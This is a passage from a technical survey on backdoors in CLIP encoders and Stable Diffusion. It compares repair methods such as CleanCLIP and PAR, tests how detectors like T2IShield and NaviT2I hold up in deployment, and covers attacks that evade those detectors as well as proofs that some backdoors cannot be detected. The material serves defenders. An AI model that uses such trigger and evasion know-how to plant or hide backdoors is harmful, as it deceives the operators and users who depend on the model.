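The paper's headline figures of 100% and 93% come from two different versions of the method. If a defender has to pick one, the black image looks safer, since it was within two points of the best result on the patch and clearly better on the style. With only 100 prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

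The repair also worked when the defender knew only part of the trigger. The full trigger for the patch was "New Trigger". Retraining with only "New" removed the patch from 99% of the pictures, and retraining with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. This is useful because the methods for locating triggers sometimes miss a word, particularly in sentences. Aravindan and colleagues conclude that their method is effective in all practical scenarios, but one two-word phrase and one attack are far too little evidence for that claim.

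The assumption that the trigger has no meaning fails when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. If the trigger is "beautiful cat", removing it from "a beautiful cat on a windowsill" leaves a prompt without a cat, and the student would learn to draw an empty windowsill. The defender could give the teacher "a cat on a windowsill" instead, but Aravindan and colleagues didn't test this. They also scored the pictures for general quality and not for how well they matched the prompt, so their figures might not reflect the kind of damage that UCE caused. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) proposes another repair for the same attack, but it also requires the defender to know the trigger.

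### CleanCLIP: repair without knowing the trigger

Sometimes a defender suspects an encoder but has no triggered prompt or image to start from. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found in *CleanCLIP* that fine-tuning the encoder on clean pairs of images and captions does little to remove the backdoor when it uses CLIP's usual training objective. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, a patch trigger still worked 99.8% of the time. The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

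CleanCLIP therefore adds a second objective. It makes an altered copy of each image, for example with different colours or a distortion, and trains the encoder to give the copy an embedding close to the original's and far from those of other images. It does the same with slightly reworded captions. The total loss is

L_CLIP + λ · L_self

where L_self has the same form as CLIP's own loss, with the altered copy in the caption's place. This part of the training compares images only with images and texts only with texts, which should weaken the link between a trigger in the image and a word in the caption.

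Both parts are necessary. With L_self alone, the patch's success rate fell to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy also fell, from 19% to 13%, because the model was losing the learned matches between texts and images. With both parts, the success rate was 10.5% and accuracy was 18%. For three other triggers, the success rate ranged from 0.1% to 11.1%. CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, also cut the success rate from 94.6% to 17% on a version of OpenAI's CLIP that Bansal and colleagues had poisoned.

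Removing a patch trigger depends heavily on the amount and source of clean data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 50% of the time. With 100,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO instead of pairs from the original dataset, it still worked 29% of the time. The faint whole-image trigger, by contrast, was easy to remove with as few as 10,000 pairs.

### What later tests found

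Bansal and colleagues' patch and blended-in picture were both random noise in the versions that later researchers tested. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) suspected that CleanCLIP worked on such triggers because its image alterations include something similar. They tried triggers made of stripes, triangles and the word "Watermarked", which remain visible after the alterations. Adding stripes to the alterations helped against one striped trigger but not against the text, and a defender cannot add every pattern an attacker might choose.

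Their own repair, called PAR, doesn't alter the images strongly. It pushes the encoder's embeddings away from those of the backdoored original, while CLIP's usual loss on clean pairs restores the match between images and texts. The distance it increases is

D = 2 − 2 · mean cos(new embedding, old embedding)

Once D passes a threshold, the push stops and only the usual loss remains. The table shows how often each trigger still worked after the two repairs, both of which used 250,000 clean pairs. Before repair, the rates were between 86% and 100%.

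| Trigger | ResNet-50: CleanCLIP | ResNet-50: PAR | ViT-B/32: CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32: PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

PAR is better throughout, but the striped patch still works about half the time. The result also depends on how the encoder is used. The 15.9% for triangles comes from classifying photographs. When Singh and colleagues used the same repaired encoder to find captions for images, the attacker's target was still among the top five captions for 91.5% of triggered images.

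Synthetic data can replace the clean pairs, which helps because 250,000 verified pairs are hard to get. With 500,000 synthetic images and captions, PAR reduced the striped patch's success rate to 3.7%, though accuracy fell to 48%, compared with 54.4% after repair with real pairs.

PAR has a drawback for image generators that Singh and colleagues don't discuss. Their threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new embeddings have almost nothing in common with the old ones. That is harmless if the image and text encoders are used only with each other. But Stable Diffusion's denoising network was trained on the old text embeddings and would probably need retraining to use the new ones. A stored search index would also need rebuilding.

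Tests from 2026 confirm that fine-tuning is unreliable. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) compares four fine-tuning repairs on attacks that succeeded over 98% of the time before repair. The average success rate was still 50% after CleanCLIP, 36% after PAR, 24% after CleanerCLIP and 23% after ABD. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), four earlier attacks still succeeded 64.5% to 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. Both papers present new methods that look better when the older repairs perform badly, but Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning is unreliable.

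A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate after the repair, and so can't tell whether the backdoor now works 0.1% of the time or 91%. It is better to reconstruct the trigger first and retrain with it, as Sun and colleagues do in InverTune. The repair in *CLIP-Inspector* works the same way and also requires a small set of clean, correctly labeled images.

### When to discard the model

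Wang and colleagues timed each step on an RTX 3080 graphics card.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Generating the picture | 14.0 seconds |
| Detection, norm test | 0.009 seconds |
| Detection, covariance test | 0.036 seconds |
| Locating the trigger, with CLIP | 39.4 seconds |
| Erasing it with ReFACT | 62.8 seconds |
| Erasing it with UCE | 5.4 seconds |

Going from a prompt to a model repaired with ReFACT therefore takes just under two minutes. Locating the trigger takes, on average, only about as long as generating three pictures, so long prompts will take longer.

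Speed is rarely a good reason to keep a backdoored model. If the backdoor is in a standard text encoder, loading the official copy is just as quick and more thorough. If it is in a LoRA adapter, the operator can delete the adapter. Removing one trigger can also leave others in place. Struppek and colleagues put 32 backdoors into a single encoder, and an operator who relies on flagged prompts will find each trigger only after someone has used it.

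Repair makes sense when the model contains fine-tuning that would be expensive to repeat, the operator knows the trigger, and the repaired model passes a check. To check it, the operator can generate pictures with and without the trigger from the same starting noise and compare them, then try related words and normal uses of the trigger word. If the target still appears, or the pictures with the trigger are clearly worse, the operator should replace the model. The operator should also replace it if scans point to a backdoor but nobody can recover the trigger, because it would be unclear whether fine-tuning had made the model safe. If the model has to stay in use until a replacement is ready, the operator should at least screen its prompts.

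## Testing whether a defence would hold in use

A detector's reported accuracy applies to the attacks, models and prompts that its developers tested. In use, the detector will encounter unpublished triggers, and nearly all the prompts it receives will be clean. An operator can't reproduce those conditions in advance, but can check how demanding the published tests were.

### Six tests for a reported accuracy

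| Test | What it guards against | How often developers of prompt detectors run it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers not used to set up the detector | Memorised triggers | Usually |
| Attacks not used to design it | Reliance on one attack's side effects | Sometimes |
| Another model architecture | Signals that exist in only one kind of network | Sometimes, often with lower scores |
| Prompts in several languages | False alarms on unfamiliar text | Apparently never |
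| An adaptive attack | An attacker who has read the paper | Often, but with only one or two attacks |
| Replication by other researchers | Favourable settings and plain errors | Rarely |

Even a detector that learns only from clean prompts can have settings that depend on known attacks. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* seems to choose the settings for its detector, SET, using the same five attacks as its main test, so none of the five was unseen. It would be better to choose the settings on four attacks, test the detector on the fifth, and repeat until each attack has been held out once.

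The evaluations lack a test on non-English prompts, even though it is the easiest test to run. Most of their prompts come from MS-COCO or DiffusionDB, which are almost entirely in English. Clean generators react strongly to some non-Latin characters, so a detector that learned normal behaviour from English prompts might flag many harmless Korean or Arabic ones. An operator can check this without a backdoored model by translating 1,000 clean prompts into each language the service supports and counting how many the detector flags.

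Adaptive tests are more common, but the people who run them have usually built the defence themselves and have little reason to try hard to break it. For example, the adaptive attack on DECREE used only one kind of penalty. An attack by researchers who set out to evade a detector is a harder test.

Replications sometimes produce very different results, as they have for T2IShield's detection of EvilEdit. Li, Liu and colleagues reported 85.3% accuracy in September 2026, which means T2IShield must have caught at least 70% of the triggered prompts. T2IShield's developers had measured only 4% for its norm test and 1% for its covariance test in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* supports the low figures, because its attention maps for EvilEdit still differed from word to word, while those for VillanDiffusion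 looked alike. An operator should therefore not rely on T2IShield to catch EvilEdit.

Some disagreements may come from how researchers label the test prompts. A prompt can contain the trigger and still produce an ordinary picture. When *BackdoorDM* tested EvilEdit by turning dogs into cats, GPT-4o found the target in 61% of the pictures from triggered prompts, while an image classifier found it in only 37%. Suppose a detector flags exactly the prompts GPT-4o counts as successful attacks. Its recall is 61% if every prompt with the trigger counts as triggered, and 100% if only the successful ones do. In their BlackMirror tests, Li, Xu and colleagues dealt with this by having a vision-language model check whether each picture showed the intended effect. Results are hard to compare across papers when a paper doesn't say which definition it used.

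### When triggered prompts are rare

Most of these tests use about as many triggered prompts as clean ones, which hides the effect of rarity. If r is the share of prompts that are triggered, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r · R / (r · R + (1 − r) · F)

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger, and its detector has 98% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. The detector raises 98 real alarms and 19,998 false ones (2% of the 999,900 clean prompts), so only about one alarm in 205 is real.

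Existing detectors can raise many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran three detectors on an unmodified Stable Diffusion, where every alarm is false. T2IShield's covariance test flagged 6.3% of the prompts, its norm test 9.6% and UFID 15.4%. At those rates, a million clean prompts would cause between 63,000 and 154,000 false alarms, depending on the detector.

The operator can set a stricter threshold, add a second check for flagged prompts, or do both. The effect can be estimated by assuming that the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. A 2% false alarm rate then puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the clean average. For the second check, the table uses BlackMirror's average results (95% recall and 15% false alarms) and assumes that its errors are unrelated to the first detector's.

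| Set-up | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 2.05 standard deviations | 98 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Threshold at 3 | 87 | 1,350 | 6% |
| Threshold at 4 | 54 | 32 | 63% |
| Threshold at 2.05, then BlackMirror | 93 | 3,000 | 3% |
| Threshold at 3, then BlackMirror | 82 | 202 | 29% |

At the strictest threshold, most alarms are real, but the defence misses almost half of the triggered prompts. Combining a moderate threshold with a second check gives a better balance. BlackMirror needs five extra pictures for each flagged prompt, which adds about 7,000 pictures to the million at a threshold of 3 and about 100,000 at 2.05.

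Both assumptions are optimistic. Real scores probably don't follow a normal distribution, so a strict threshold may cause more false alarms than the table shows. Two checks may also fail on the same prompts. If both wrongly flag a prompt because it contains a strange list of style keywords, the second check removes few of the false alarms. It also can't catch any triggered prompt that the first one missed.

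Published tests are too small to show that a detector is good enough for such a service. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 clean prompts. A test with no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean nearly 3,000 false alarms per million clean prompts. To show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, the operator would need to test about 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm. Generating one picture for each prompt would take about 62 hours on one RTX 3090, at 7.4 seconds per picture.

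Pooling the alarms by word is more efficient than judging each one alone. If the trigger is "latte", the detector would flag about 98 of 100 prompts containing it, compared with about two of 100 containing an ordinary word. A word with an unusually high share of alarms is worth testing in a few unrelated prompts. Some harmless words will also have a high share, because the detector consistently misclassifies prompts that contain them, and the method won't work for a trigger that has no fixed wording.

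### Two attacks that broke an assumption

In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, while T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I detected only 2% to 25.8% of the triggered prompts. These defences failed because they relied on the trigger being a fixed string. Every blocklist relies on this too, as does any method that looks for the one word responsible.

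Zhang and colleagues report that IBA, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger, succeeded 97.5% of the time, while T2IShield's two tests and UFID flagged 3% or less of the triggered prompts. The three detectors flagged these prompts less often than ordinary prompts on the unmodified model. T2IShield assumes that triggered prompts produce uniform attention, and this assumption failed for IBA.

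These figures come from the attacks' developers, who had an interest in making the detectors look weak. However, later tests in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* confirm the IBA result for T2IShield and UFID. Both research groups have published their code, so developers of new detectors could include these attacks in their tests.

Checking where the model came from still works against both attacks. IBA changes the text encoder, so loading the official encoder removes the backdoor. The meaning-based backdoor is in the denoising network, so comparing that network with the official weights would reveal it if the network is supposed to be unmodified.

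### Whether some backdoors are impossible to detect

For some classifiers, better detectors cannot solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that these classifiers can be given undetectable backdoors, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored models from clean ones noticeably better than by guessing. Against such backdoors, an efficient detector that outputs only "flag" or "pass" has a recall practically equal to its false alarm rate, so its AUROC is about 50%.

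They prove two separate results, which give the detector different amounts of access.

The black-box result covers any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let software verify who issued a message. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, and only the attacker has the secret key to produce one. If nobody can forge such signatures, which is a standard assumption, a tester without the key can't efficiently find a single input on which the two models differ, however carefully they choose the inputs. But the signature check is part of the model, so someone with the weights may well find it.

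The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even with the weights and the training data, a detector can't find the backdoor, because the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof applies to two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It also depends on widely held but unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution.

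Neither proof directly covers CLIP or Stable Diffusion, because both proofs are about classifiers, while CLIP outputs an embedding and Stable Diffusion a picture. Both systems also have many trained layers, unlike the designs in the white-box proof. The black-box idea would probably carry over to an image generator, since a signature check could in principle control any kind of output. A customer of a hosted service should therefore not treat a large set of normal test pictures as proof that the model is clean. The customer could still notice the backdoor once the trigger is in use, for example if a prompt for a boat returned a picture of a singer.

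*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to networks scrambled by a cryptographic procedure. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that this procedure is far from practical and that even the clean models would have to contain scrambled circuits. They also point out that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features gives its owner no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

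Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that is closer to image encoders. The attacker can take any input and find a very different one with almost the same embedding, which nobody else can do efficiently. The backdoor is hidden in the first layer, a random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. Leaving out smaller factors, even a detector with unlimited computing power can have an advantage (recall minus false alarm rate) of at most about

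√(m/n)

If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the detector could then be right at most 55% of the time.

The proof requires that the first layer stay random and unchanged during training, and that the remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch differences between inputs too much. CLIP doesn't meet the first condition because its first layer is trained along with the rest, and nothing in its training enforces the second. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the idea to two modern kinds of image classifier, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

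*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical result in the defender's favour for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The training procedure has to learn from that data which inputs count as triggered. A defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is impossible to reconstruct.

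This argument has limited practical use. If the attacker used 500 triggered examples, a service that receives 100 triggered prompts per million would have to collect five million prompts to get as many, and know which ones were triggered. Kaneko tested the argument on language models, and it doesn't apply to attacks such as EvilEdit that change the weights directly. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule once the defender has examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

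The theorems rule out a detector that works on every possible model. They don't show that the backdoors now known in CLIP and Stable Diffusion are undetectable, and scanners find many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data are unlikely to meet their definition of undetectable.

Some protections don't rely on detecting the backdoor. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. This would take the supplier much more work than training alone, and it suits only buyers who can specify the whole procedure. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. Further training is less dependable, since signature-based backdoors can survive it.

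### Layers for someone who holds the weights

Suppose a small company runs a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model with two downloaded adapters. It serves 10,000 prompts a day, and on average one of them contains a trigger. Generating the pictures takes about 21 hours a day on one RTX 3090.

| Layer | What it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load the official text encoder | Backdoors in the encoder, whatever the trigger | Seconds, plus the loss of any fine-tuning in the encoder |
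| Compare the denoising network's hash with the official one | Changes to a network that should be unmodified | Seconds |
| Scan each adapter with TokenScanner | Triggers that work as single tokens | Up to 3.4 seconds per adapter, plus a few minutes to test the candidates if it raises an alarm |
| Remove invisible characters and warn about mixed scripts | Special characters | Almost nothing in an English-language service |
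| Check every prompt with NaviT2I | Fixed words and phrases that got past the other layers | 3.3 hours of computing a day |
| Check flagged prompts with BlackMirror | False alarms | 9.3 hours a day for the extra pictures, plus a vision-language model |

The company should first ask whether it needs the fine-tuned model and the adapters. If the official encoder and denoising network are good enough, and it trusts the original publisher, it can use those and skip the last two layers of defence. The character filter is still worth keeping because odd characters affect clean models too.

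In this example, the company wants the fine-tuned style, so the denoising network's hash can't match the official one and the company needs to check prompts instead. In the BlackMirror tests, NaviT2I caught 85% of triggered prompts and flagged 9% of clean ones. At that rate it would flag about 900 clean prompts a day. BlackMirror would generate 4,500 extra pictures to check them, and about 135 false alarms would remain. Together, the two detectors would have about an 81% chance of catching the one triggered prompt if their errors are unrelated, and a much lower chance if the trigger is based on meaning. With both checks, the service would need about 33 hours of computing a day, so it would need a second graphics card.

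Raising NaviT2I's threshold until it flags 1% of clean prompts would cut the extra pictures to 500, about an hour's work, and leave 15 false alarms a day. NaviT2I would also miss more triggered prompts.

A cheaper alternative to BlackMirror is to send the flagged prompts to an official, unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion. If the check runs before generation, as NaviT2I's does, the service generates no extra pictures, and it doesn't have to refuse anyone. About 9% of honest users would get a picture without the special style. For most services, that is probably better than adding a second graphics card and reviewing 135 alarms. The company can still group the alarms by word to look for the trigger.

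### Layers for someone who rents a hosted model

Suppose a designer buys 1,000 pictures a month from a hosted service and publishes 50 of them. At a made-up price of $0.04 each, the pictures cost $40 a month. The designer can't examine or replace any part of the service's model.

| Layer | What it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the provider which encoder, base model and adapters it uses and how it checked them | Models of unknown origin | One email, but the designer has to trust the answer |
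| Remove odd characters from copied prompts | Special characters in text from web pages or prompt tools | Almost nothing |
| Compare each picture with the prompt by eye | Wrong objects, logos and styles | A few seconds per picture |
| Run BlackMirror on the pictures to be published | Persistent differences that a person might overlook | $0.20 per picture for five extra images, plus the language and vision-language models |
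| Rewrite a prompt that looks suspicious | Triggers that depend on exact wording | One language-model call and one new picture |

Running BlackMirror on all 1,000 pictures would cost an extra $200, five times the original bill, while checking only the 50 meant for publication would cost $10. Testing the service with hundreds of trial prompts before signing up would be a poor use of money, because those prompts probably wouldn't contain the trigger.

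The designer should rewrite only suspicious prompts, because rewriting also alters harmless ones. If an unrequested object or logo still appears after rewriting, the designer can send the original prompt to a service that uses a different model. The designer can also ask which encoder that service uses, since a second provider with the same backdoored encoder might return the same wrong picture.
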